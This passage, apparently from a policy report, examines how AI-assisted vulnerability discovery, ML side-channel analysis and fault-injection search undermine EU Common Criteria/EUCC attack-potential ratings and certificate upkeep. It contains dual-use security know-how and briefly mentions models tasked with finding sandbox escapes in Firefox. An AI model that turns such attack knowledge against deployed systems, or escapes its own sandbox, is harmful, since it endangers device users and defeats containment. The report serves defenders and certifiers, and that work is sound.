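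Side-channel attacks now use machine learning for much of the statistical analysis. Earlier studies mostly recovered one byte of a key from recordings that a person had trimmed to the relevant part. In *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, Gammell and Roy (2026) attacked whole keys using untrimmed recordings from three existing datasets. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card, which counts as standard equipment. They also released the trained networks.

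Language models can also turn a research paper into a working attack, a job that otherwise takes an expert. Georges Gagnerot of eShard, a company that sells side-channel software, gave a model a 2021 paper and public recordings of a chip with two kinds of protection. *Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI* (Gagnerot, 2026) reports that the model reproduced the attack within an hour. Further work cut the number of recordings the attack needed from 15,000 to about 10,000. The project took about 24 hours of computing and half a day of Gagnerot's attention.

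The hours saved on understanding the paper affect a rating more than needing fewer recordings does. At one recording per second, 15,000 recordings take just over four hours and 10,000 take just under three, and ENISA gives both times the same points. Needing fewer recordings would matter if the card limited how many times anyone could use a key. A limit of 12,000 uses would have stopped the original attack but not the improved one.

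*SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further towards replacing the expert. Its agent takes one instruction in plain language, runs a standard set of side-channel tests and gives a verdict with numerical evidence. The researchers tried it with three language models on 13 sets of recordings from smartcards, microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips. It succeeded in 87.7% to 94.6% of assessments, depending on the model, and took 253 seconds on average. An ordinary agent without the tools and library of 155 documents never succeeded, so the experts who assembled them supplied much of the skill. Once such a package exists, a proficient person can plausibly do the analysis in Example B.

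All three projects started from existing recordings, though, and somebody had already done the laboratory work. None of them broke a certified card.

The most powerful machine-learning attacks also need a training copy of the card, with a key that the attacker knows or can set. ENISA treats these attacks as impractical if the attacker can't do the training. If only a few of the developer's own staff can get such copies, needing one adds 9 points. This protection can disappear if the developer sells a similar product with weaker defences, because an attacker can train on that instead. If anybody can buy the similar product but nobody has publicised that it works for training, the requirement adds 2 points rather than 9.

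Card laboratories are also better prepared for machine learning than software laboratories are for agents. ENISA's catalogue of attacks that evaluators must consider already includes machine learning, and BSI has published a guideline on evaluating it. The ratings of recently certified cards should therefore reflect some of this progress.

Axel York Poschmann of PQShield, a cryptography vendor, argues in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that AI's advantage in side-channel work is "more incremental than transformational". He says language models are good at connecting information across large amounts of code, while side-channel work already relied on statistics and structured data. PQShield benefits if customers believe that hardware still needs specialists. Gagnerot, whose company sells an AI platform, has the opposite interest but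 also thinks experts remain necessary, though he expects experts who use AI to replace those who don't. A card with no points to spare, like the rescored Example B, can lose its rating even if AI's gain is incremental.

### Finding the right fault

Another way to attack a chip is to disturb it briefly, such as by dropping its supply voltage, so that it skips a check or miscalculates. Most of the work is finding a combination of timing, voltage and duration that causes a useful error without just crashing the chip. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes search software that learns from each attempt. On an encryption program and a simple loop, it found a useful fault with 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than established search methods, and 26 to 1,237 times faster. It also succeeded on a password check, where the established methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts.

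Hossain and colleagues work for Keysight, which sells the tool. If the tool's smallest time saving carried over to a card, a month-long search would take little more than a day, which supports the assumption in Example B that identification could shrink to under a week. ENISA lists workstations for electrical disturbances as standard equipment, so they add few points. The saving affects only identification, because ENISA assumes that the next attacker can get the timing and location of the disturbance from the script.

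But the tests used three copies of one training board, with the power supply exposed and a working method of disturbing it already in place. The software could reset the board after every failure. ENISA warns that some cards disable themselves when they detect an attack, so a search that needs hundreds of failures could use up many cards. A more efficient search uses up fewer, but the attacker still has to get them.

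### How long does a design stay secret?

Reverse engineering can undermine the points for secret knowledge if it lets the attacker work out the design from the product. In his slides, O'Donoghue asks whether reverse engineering removes the need for knowledge of the product, though he notes that the Common Criteria do not quite treat it that way.

Models are already good at one part of this. GPT-5.6 usually found the flaw in a compiled program when it had a patched version to compare. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, claims in a webinar advertisement, *How is agentic AI changing the way hardware gets hacked?* (2026), that researchers who give models access to firmware and real devices can explore both in ways that used to be impractical. The advertisement gives no success rates.

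A model can only analyse a program that the attacker has. Many makers of connected devices publish their firmware updates online, so points for restricted knowledge of that firmware are doubtful. A smartcard's program is inside the chip, often encrypted, and extracting it may require a physical attack. ENISA classes a workstation for reverse-engineering chips as bespoke equipment. The last column of the table for Example C therefore shows what could happen if the design leaked. There is no evidence yet that a model can recover the design from a finished card.

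Some hardware designs are already public. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used agents to search three open-source root-of-trust projects for security flaws. Roots of trust are the components that check a system's software before it starts. One of the three ships in Google's Chromebooks, and most of the team worked at Google at the time. The agents found 64 flaws that the projects' maintainers confirmed as new. In a separate test on 34 known flaws, the best model found 17.

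The agents looked for missing defences against physical attacks, such as a check that the program should repeat in case an attacker disrupts the first one, but they didn't carry out any physical attacks. A list of missing defences could help an attacker with the right equipment find a weak spot faster. The manufacturer can't patch flaws in the permanent start-up code or the circuits, so those flaws remain in every device already sold.

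Developers of certified chips keep their most sensitive designs on isolated networks, and the points for critical knowledge depend on that isolation. Dan O'Loughlin of the chip maker Qualcomm, the listed speaker for ICCC's *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026), wants to relax it. The talk's abstract says engineers and evaluators increasingly need cloud services and advanced AI tools, which the site rules effectively prohibit. Qualcomm would gain from cheaper design work, but moving critical designs to outside computers could weaken the secrecy that earns the points.

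### The software on the card

Physical barriers don't help when a card's software has a flaw that an attacker can exploit through an ordinary card reader. If a proficient person using an AI model finds such a flaw in under a week, and anybody can then use the script within an hour, the attack scores 7 points and the card gets no rating. The attack would score only 13 if a human expert needed more than a month to find the flaw, so the card would have failed without AI too. The rating has always depended on the card having no such flaws, rather than on their being hard to find, and ENISA requires developers to correct any software error that the evaluators discover.

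AI therefore changes the chance that somebody finds a flaw the laboratory missed. O'Donoghue considers smartcard software fairly simple, so it should have fewer flaws to find than a browser. Searching without the source code can also be slow. ENISA describes cards that respond to a hidden command only if five bytes are correct, which leaves about 1.1 trillion possibilities. At 100 attempts per second, trying them all would take almost 350 years, and no model can make the card answer faster. But a model with the source code could find the commands by reading it.

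Phones and other connected devices run much more software than smartcards. O'Donoghue analyses an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that exploited four vulnerabilities in turn. Each one scored only 6 to 8 points for identification, with one expert, one phone and standard equipment. He adds that successful remote attacks on such areas are rare and that almost all combine several flaws, most of which would be useless alone. The smartcard tables hardly account for the difficulty of combining flaws, so they may underrate the skill these attacks took before AI.

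### Security modules and payment terminals

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a separate scale for larger devices. It covers hardware security modules (tamper-resistant computers that store an organisation's keys), payment terminals and tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers work. The enclosures of these devices often contain sensors that detect drilling or opening.

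| Rating factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: under an hour; up to a day; a week; a month; longer | 0; 1; 2; 3; 5 | 0; 2; 3; 4; 7 |
| Expertise: layman; proficient; expert; multiple experts | 0; 1; 2; 5 | 0; 1; 3; 6 |
| Knowledge: public; restricted; sensitive | 0; 2; 3 | 0; 2; 4 |
| One sample: non-functional; functional; fully operational | 1; 2; 4 | 1; 2; 4 |
| Equipment: none; standard; specialised; bespoke; multiple bespoke | 0; 1; 3; 5; 7 | 0; 2; 4; 6; 8 |
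| Window of opportunity: unlimited; easy; moderate; difficult | 0; 1; 2; 4 | 0; 1; 3; 5 |

A device needs 14 points to resist Basic attackers, 16 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 35 for High. Time and expertise can supply at most 23 of the 35 points needed for High, a much smaller share than on the smartcard scale or in the CEM. Samples count for more here, because evaluators multiply the points when an attack needs several devices. An attack that needs more than ten fully operational devices gets 20 points for them in each phase.

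Suppose an expert spends over a month working out an attack on a payment terminal, using public information, specialised equipment and one functional terminal. A proficient attacker then repeats it with similar equipment in less than a day of risky access to a terminal in use. The attack scores 12 + 14 = 26, so the terminal resists Moderate attackers. The AI help from Example B lowers the score by only 4 points, to 22, but that still puts the terminal one band lower.

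On this scale, evaluators also divide the elapsed hours by three when a machine can work unattended, because a computer can run for 24 hours a day and a person works for eight. Three weeks of unattended searching therefore count as 168 hours, just under a working month. The rule doesn't account for how much faster than a person the machine works, or for how many copies the attacker runs.

ENISA has not yet added advice on rating software attacks to this document. This is a serious gap for payment terminals and network-connected security modules, because an attacker who gets in over the network does not need to open the device.

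### Cars

Cars lose their physical protection in the same way. Suppose an attack on a car's control unit takes an expert a month and requires restricted information, specialised equipment and several days' access to the car. Under ISO/SAE 21434, it scores 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21, which is low feasibility. If a flaw in the car's mobile connection lets the expert do the same remotely with ordinary tools, equipment and access each score 0. The total falls to 13, which is high feasibility, even if AI saves no time. If an AI model also lets a proficient person finish in a week, the total falls to 7.

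A remote attack can also spread to other devices. O'Donoghue points out that stealing a device's unique key breaks only that device, unless the attacker can easily repeat the theft on others. For a car maker, the points for access and equipment are therefore reliable only as long as no remote route leads to the same component.

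## Can evaluators restore the rating by using the same tools?

The most obvious way to restore the rating is for the laboratory to attack the product with the attackers' own tools before certifying it. The laboratory would run the models and fuzzers, the developer would fix the vulnerabilities found, and the laboratory would repeat the search until it found nothing more. An attacker with the same tools should then find nothing either and would again need months of expert work to break the product, so the rating would mean what it did before.

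This argument allows for remaining flaws, as long as each takes more effort to exploit than the certificate covers. But it assumes that a search will run out of flaws to find, that the laboratory will search as well as later attackers, and that laboratories can get the tools and use them on confidential products.

### Do bugs run out?

Security researchers were debating twenty years ago whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities improves software. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that any improvement should have been noticeable by then. The data did not rule out that people kept finding vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. If the rate is constant, the supply is so large that fixing one flaw hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another.

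Ozment and Schechter found more encouraging evidence in OpenBSD, which they studied in *Milk or Wine*. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and separated old flaws from new ones, because flaws in new code can hide a decline among the old. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% had been present when the study began, and reports of these became significantly rarer. The decline was slow, and it began later and was less rapid than Ozment had predicted from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

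All these studies count reports, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look as well as how many flaws remain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for the web server Tomcat, and found that the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, concluded that how soon people find the first few vulnerabilities in a new release depends more on circumstances outside the software than on its quality.

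The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD illustrates the problem. It dates from about 1999, so it was in the code for nearly all of the period when researchers saw OpenBSD improving.

### What repeat scans found in 2026

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Its engineers had seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and the model had found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They design Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it, which limits how obscure its flaws can be, but they add that this limit could disappear if AI-written code outgrows human understanding. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

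Firefox has not reached that point. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla then built its own search system and used it with Opus 4.6 to find more. It later found the 271 flaws in Firefox 150 by using Mythos Preview in the same system. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

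In November, another company's model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, by OpenAI's account. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated them as high severity. Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but its engineers had been scanning Firefox with leading models since then.

Counts for individual releases are hard to compare. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release now covers less time. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). That is about half of the 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally and fixed in Firefox 150.

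The program curl is a better test because many people have searched it for vulnerabilities with different tools, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the results. The table draws on Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The June figures come from Paganini's *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (2026).

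| 2026 | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to May | Three AI tools, over eight to ten months | 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities |
| May | One scan with Mythos Preview | One low-severity vulnerability and about 20 other bugs |
| June | AISLE and other outside researchers | 18 vulnerabilities fixed in one release, one of them 25 years old |
| October | Outside reports | 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity |
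| November | Anthropic's scanning service | 45 reports, of which the maintainers accepted five, all low severity |

After the May scan, Stenberg wrote that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find because earlier tools had already found the easy ones, though he did not think the end was near. Researchers found the 25-year-old flaw within weeks, so an evaluator who had seen only that scan might have called curl nearly clean while the flaw was still in the code. According to AISLE (2026), which found six of the 18 flaws, Stenberg's post about the scan set off a wave of research.

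curl's bug bounty yielded 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026, as Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, reports. That is about one a month. In 2026 the project had confirmed 81 by November, from all sources, or more than seven a month. There are some signs that the serious flaws are becoming rarer. Many recent reports describe combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and the maintainers have raised the standard for calling something a vulnerability. But October's high-severity flaw was only the third that they had published since 2021, and it came after all the earlier searches.

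Better methods can reveal more flaws even without a new generation of models. Yan Shoshitaishvili, one of the builders of Mechanical Phish, now leads a team at Arizona State University that searches the Linux kernel. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that the team found about 300 flaws with OpenAI's GPT models. It found about 600 after organising the models' work differently, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Tony Anscombe, who wrote the article, hopes discovery will peak once AI has worked through the world's existing software, but admits this may be misplaced optimism.

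So a given method does run out of flaws to find, but in these programs each better method has found new ones. When a laboratory searches until its tool finds nothing, the result mostly shows the limits of the tool rather than how many flaws remain.

### A model of repeated search

The benefit of the laboratory's search also depends on whether attackers tend to find the same flaws. In 2004 Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla's argument on a mailing list, saying that experience showed a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and those others find. Rescorla (2004) replied that nobody had studied the matter enough.

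Suppose a program has 100 flaws and one run of a tool finds 50 of them on average. The developer fixes what each run finds. There are three simple cases:

- **Independent misses.** Every flaw has a 50% chance of discovery in every run. After n runs, 100 × 0.5ⁿ flaws remain.
- **Partly correlated misses.** Fifty flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery per run, and 50 are hard, with a 10% chance. After n runs, 50 × 0.1ⁿ + 50 × 0.9ⁿ remain.
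- **Identical misses.** The tool finds the same 50 flaws every time and never finds the others.

| Runs by the laboratory | Flaws left, independent misses | Flaws left, partly correlated | Flaws left, identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 41 | 50 |
| 5 | 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 17 | 50 |
| 20 | Almost none | 6 | 50 |

The next table gives the number of flaws an attacker can expect to find after the laboratory has done ten runs.

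| What the attacker does | Independent | Partly correlated | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same tool once | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Runs the same tool ten times | 0.1 | 11 | 0 |
| Runs a stronger model once, which finds 90% of what is left | 0.1 | 16 | 45 |

Using the same tools restores the rating best if each run misses flaws independently, because ten runs then leave almost no flaws for any attacker to find. If every run misses the same flaws, the rating holds against an attacker with the same tool but not against one with a better tool. Real tools probably fall between these cases. Their results vary from run to run, as in Forescout's tests, but stronger models keep finding flaws that weaker ones missed.

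If the tool's misses are partly correlated between runs, an attacker who runs the same tool just once after the laboratory's ten runs still has about an 83% chance of finding at least one flaw. If the misses were independent, the chance would be about 5%.

An evaluator can't easily tell which case applies. A common way to estimate how many flaws remain is to compare two searches. If two runs find 50 flaws each and 25 are in both lists, each run seems to have found half of the flaws, so the total is about 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100. This estimate is correct if the runs miss flaws independently. But in the partly correlated case, the two lists would share 41 flaws, and the same formula would give a total of 61. Since the two runs together would have found 59, the evaluator would conclude that two flaws remained when 41 did.

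Comparing different tools should give a better estimate than running one tool repeatedly, since different tools are less likely to miss the same flaws. There is little public data on how much their findings overlap. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) describes a test by Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who considers the danger of Mythos exaggerated. Two cheaper Claude models found eight vulnerabilities for 75 cents, two of which matched findings by Mythos. Eight flaws are too few to estimate how many each tool misses, though such a small overlap in a larger sample would suggest that each misses a lot.

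### One search against many

The laboratory searches before the product is certified, but attackers can search for as long as it is in use. Ten searches at the price of the OpenBSD search would cost about $200,000, which could double the cost of an evaluation. If CERT-EU is right that prices fall tenfold with each generation of models, an attacker could buy the same ten searches one generation later for $20,000, or spend the money on a stronger model.

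The rating scale makes this harder still because it counts calendar time. To give the network program in Example A even AVA_VAN level 2 against a proficient attacker with a public model, the evaluator has to show that the attack takes more than a month. Suppose the attacker runs 1,000 agents in parallel for 30 days, and each run takes an hour and costs $20. The search would then consist of 720,000 runs and cost $14.4 million. Few attackers would pay that much, but the scale has no row for the attacker's budget. A laboratory could not match such a search, so it would have to extrapolate from a much shorter one, and the example with the two lists shows that such an extrapolation can be badly wrong.

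The laboratory may, however, have source code that attackers don't. Suppose that in the partly correlated case this raises its chance of finding each hard flaw from 10% to 30% per run, while the attacker's chance stays at 10%. Ten runs by the laboratory then leave an average of 1.4 flaws instead of 17, and the attacker's single run finds an average of 0.14 instead of 1.7, a twelvefold improvement for the same number of laboratory runs. But laboratories receive source code only at level 3 and above, and the advantage disappears when the code is public, as in Example A.

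Evaluators can also test one layer of defence at a time. Firefox displays web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. When Mozilla uses a model to look for ways out of the sandbox, the search starts from the assumption that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process. A real attacker would first have to find a flaw that gives that control. With the developer's cooperation, a laboratory could do the same, much as card laboratories do with open samples.

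Records of failed attempts are useful too. Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their searches and saw repeated attempts by the model to escape by a route that an earlier design change had closed. An evaluator could cite such logs as evidence of which attacks the model tried and why they failed, which is more informative than reporting only that it found nothing.

The developer then has to fix everything the laboratory finds. Firefox's team spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). A small company that makes one certified firewall may not be able to spare that much effort. Each fix also changes the product, so the laboratory has to search the new version.

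Fixes can also help attackers. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repairs. Attackers can do the same with any fix they can see, so a laboratory needs to search for similar flaws before the developer publishes the fix.

### Can laboratories use these tools?

Some of the strongest models are available only to organisations that their developers approve. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an access level called Daybreak Red for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing, which fits the work of an evaluation laboratory. But OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber first to selected partners within Daybreak Red and gave no date for the other customers. Access may also be slow to arrive after approval. Stenberg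 signed a contract for access to Mythos, waited for weeks, and eventually accepted a report from someone else who had access. If one laboratory has a restricted model and another doesn't, their certificates won't mean the same thing.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because developers of smartcards and other closed products may refuse to let a laboratory send their source code to an AI company's servers. The laboratory can instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, and ICCC's 2026 agenda included a talk on using local models in certification work. Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, but attackers don't have the secret source code, and a somewhat weaker model with the source may still find more vulnerabilities than a stronger one without it. The laboratory can use any model it has access to when the code is public.

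Common Criteria evaluations are supposed to be reproducible, so that another laboratory would reach the same verdict. A discovered flaw is easy to reproduce, because the evaluator can save the input that triggers it. But the certificate depends on searches that find nothing, and these are harder to reproduce because an agent may take a different path each time. The evaluator could record the exact model, the instructions, the number of runs and the budget. However, companies update and retire the models they host, so only an open-weight model is sure to be available to repeat the search years later.

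Laboratories have begun to discuss these problems in public. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) announces a talk by the German laboratory TÜVIT on its successes and failures with AI tools and on how it manages risk and keeps results reproducible. The abstract gives no figures. The title of another talk at the conference, "To Fuzz or Not to Fuzz" from Intertek Acucert Labs, suggests that laboratories have yet to agree on how to use fuzzing in certification.

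Industry raised a different objection before language models could do this work. *Added-value of high level security evaluation methodology versus Push-button testing*, a white paper from the smartcard industry association Eurosmart, criticises evaluations that consist of running a fixed set of automated tests. It argues that an attacker will find out which tests the laboratory ran and put all available effort into what it didn't test, so the certificate would save the attacker time. Supporters like such tests because they are consistent, repeatable and cheap, and need less skilled staff. Eurosmart accepts them only up to AVA_VAN level 2 and says that nothing can replace an experienced evaluator against Moderate or High attackers. Its members include card makers and laboratories that earn money from demanding evaluations, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

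Agents avoid part of this objection because they write new tests for each product, so an attacker can't get a list of the tests in advance. The easiest way to make results comparable is to require every laboratory to use the same model with the same instructions. But attackers could then run that model on other programs and compare its findings with those of a different model to learn what the required model tends to miss. A scheme could instead require several models and let each laboratory choose some of its own methods, though the results would be less uniform.

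The abstract for the ICCC's AI panel also lists the loss of evaluators' skills among the risks. Evaluators need those skills to judge a model's findings. Of curl's 45 reports in November, 41 identified real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities, and separating them took people who knew the program well. One report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described.

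## How long does a certificate's rating stay true?

Even a thorough laboratory search covers only one version of a product on one date. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets the scheme's rules, an EUCC certificate can then stay valid for up to five years, or longer with the national authority's approval. The certification body sets the period based on the product's characteristics, and the rules don't tie it to how fast attack tools improve.

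Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, followed by Mythos 5 by August and Opus 5.5 by October. That is a new model every two to three months from one company. At that pace, it would release more than 20 during a five-year certificate. Many would be small improvements, but Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6 and was much better at building exploits.

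### Keeping a certificate current

Assurance continuity is the Common Criteria term for keeping a certificate valid as the product or the threats to it change. If the product is unchanged but attacks have improved, the developer can request a reassessment. The original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis, reuses earlier results that still apply, and collects new evidence about the development site. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, replace it with one that lasts longer or has a different scope, or withdraw it.

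Reassessment could keep a rating accurate as AI improves, but it is largely voluntary. A developer may request a reassessment to confirm that the product resists current attacks, and may request a review once the certificate has less than nine months left. The certification body can also start a review for "other justified reasons", which might include a new AI model, although the regulation doesn't mention this.

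National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates every year, and they can ask for a reassessment of the products they pick. They pick according to risk, so the chance of selection varies between products. If they picked at random at the minimum rate, a product would have about an 18% chance of selection in five years.

New scoring guidance is also slow to affect existing certificates. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), applies updated guidance only to procedures that start after the guidance takes effect. If the EU adopted point values for AI attackers tomorrow, a certificate issued last month would keep its rating until its next review.

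### When somebody finds a flaw

The EUCC rules require the developer, as holder of the certificate, to watch for reports of vulnerabilities in the product and its known components. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The developer records each potential vulnerability and analyses its effect on the product.
2. Where applicable, the developer calculates the attack potential and compares it with the certificate's AVA_VAN level.
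3. If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, the developer reports it to the certification body "without undue delay".
4. If the vulnerability is residual, it may stay in the product, and the developer monitors it.
5. If it is not residual and the developer can fix it, the developer proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
6. If it is not residual and nobody can fix it, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

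The analysis has no fixed deadline. The developer must finish it in a time that suits how serious and exploitable the vulnerability is.

The developer also makes the first calculation, and has a commercial interest in a high score. A week's work with an AI model can score from 4 to 14 points, depending on how the evaluator counts the model. At AVA_VAN level 3, a vulnerability that scores 14 is residual, while one that scores 4 means the product no longer meets its rating. The certification body can ask to see the developer's information, but it first has to know about the vulnerability.

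The monitoring rule for residual vulnerabilities is narrow too. It requires the developer to make sure nobody can exploit them if the "operational environment" changes. A new AI model changes the attacker's abilities rather than the place where the product runs, so a developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Another rule requires the developer to monitor the assurance expressed in the certificate. It is broad enough to cover new models but sets no schedule for checking.

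A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the developer works on a remedy. The national authority can extend this to a year in total. A suspended certificate formally remains valid, but the developer must stop advertising the product as certified and tell purchasers about the suspension. A developer who neglects its vulnerability-handling duties gets at most 30 days to correct this before facing suspension or withdrawal of the certificate.

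Flaws in shared components are harder to trace. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in Infineon's security chips that let attackers work out private keys. The *sec-certs* study, by Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University, describes how Estonia learned that its identity cards were affected. In June an Austrian company's incident report warned EU members about two certified products. The Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library, so even following the references between certificates would not have led from those products to the card. The Estonian government received the information only in early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the cards.

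The EUCC now requires developers to warn the holders of dependent certificates, which should help if the developer knows which products contain the faulty part. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) studied the references among 5,394 certificates to see how far such flaws could spread. In March 2026, two members of the team, Matyas and Svenda, reported in slides on *sec-certs* that 16% of active certified smartcards use at least one of ten products, mostly chips. A cryptographic flaw in one of the most widely used components would reach about 70% of the products that depend on it.

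### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, whether or not the product has a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, with the same first two deadlines and a final report within a month.

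The reports go to national incident-response teams and ENISA through a platform that was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop the product (ENISA, 2026, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*). The full Act takes effect in December 2027.

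These deadlines are much tighter than those for certificates, but they apply only after a real attack. The legal definition, quoted in Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026), requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability in somebody's system without permission. If a researcher uses a model to find a flaw that lowers a firewall's score to 4 points, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it under this rule until attackers use it. Since Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, the rule will probably reveal few outdated ratings.

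### The patching dilemma

Developers who advertise an EUCC certificate may sell only products that are "strictly identical" to the certified one. Malacario and colleagues explain that any change to the product, even a security patch, formally affects the certificate. A customer can therefore stay on the certified version only by skipping the patch and keeping the flaw it fixes.

The developer can ask to extend the certificate to the changed product by sending the certification body an analysis of the change. If the change is minor, the body adds a maintenance report and the certificate continues. If the change may weaken the assurance, it is major and requires a re-evaluation. The 2025 amendment gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so the most urgent patches have to go through re-evaluation, which is the slower procedure.

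The EUCC has a partial solution. A developer can have the laboratory assess the patching process itself during the original evaluation. Afterwards, the rules depend on the type of patch:

| Patch | What the developer may do | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the evaluated part | Release it and report it within five working days | No change |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Release it and send it to the laboratory within five working days | The certification body updates it |
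| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product | The certification body acts after hearing from the laboratory |
| Makes a major change to fix a newly found vulnerability without critical effects | Apply for a review | Ordinary review, with no fast route |

Under the third row, customers can receive an urgent repair before the laboratory has finished checking it. The fourth row matters more as models find more flaws, because attackers can combine several less serious flaws and the developer has no fast way to repair them.

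Suppose a developer releases a security patch every month and each re-evaluation takes three months. By the time the laboratory finishes evaluating one version, the developer has released three more. A customer who insists on the certified version is always about three months behind on patches. Publishing a patch also makes the old version easier to attack, since a model can turn some patches into exploits within hours.

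### A firewall's certificate, month by month

The timeline follows an imaginary firewall with public source code. The developer wants AVA_VAN level 3, normally the highest available for such a product under the EUCC. Except in exceptional cases, levels 4 and 5 are open only to product types with their own approved guidance or protection profile. The events in the last column are real up to October 2026.

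| Date | The firewall | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The laboratory starts evaluating version 3.0 | |
| February 2026 | Evaluators study the design and code | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Evaluators finish their attacks and find no exploitable flaw | Selected organisations get Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | The certification body issues a certificate valid until August 2031 | Anthropic's code scanner runs on Mythos 5 |
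| October 2026 | | A downloadable model matches the cybersecurity scores that leading closed models had six to seven months earlier |
| November 2026 | A researcher reports a flaw that a proficient person with a public model can exploit within a week | |
| December 2026 | The developer releases version 3.1 with a repair and applies for re-evaluation | Attackers can use a model to compare the two versions |
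| March 2027 | The certification body issues a certificate for version 3.1 | |

The attack tests are already four months old when the certificate appears, and the rating stops being true after three of its 60 months. The certificate appears ten months after the evaluation starts, which is not unusually long, since evaluations take months or even years.

This case is also fairly fortunate, because the researcher told the developer about the flaw. If an attacker had found it first and kept it secret, the certificate for version 3.0 could have lasted until August 2031. No laboratory would have had to search the firewall again before then unless the authority picked it for its sample or somebody asked for a review.

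### What happened to products after certification

The *sec-certs* study is the largest check on how certified products fare. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that converted the public documents of 5,356 certificates into text and compared each product's maker, name and version with the product records in the US National Vulnerability Database. They checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of them correct.

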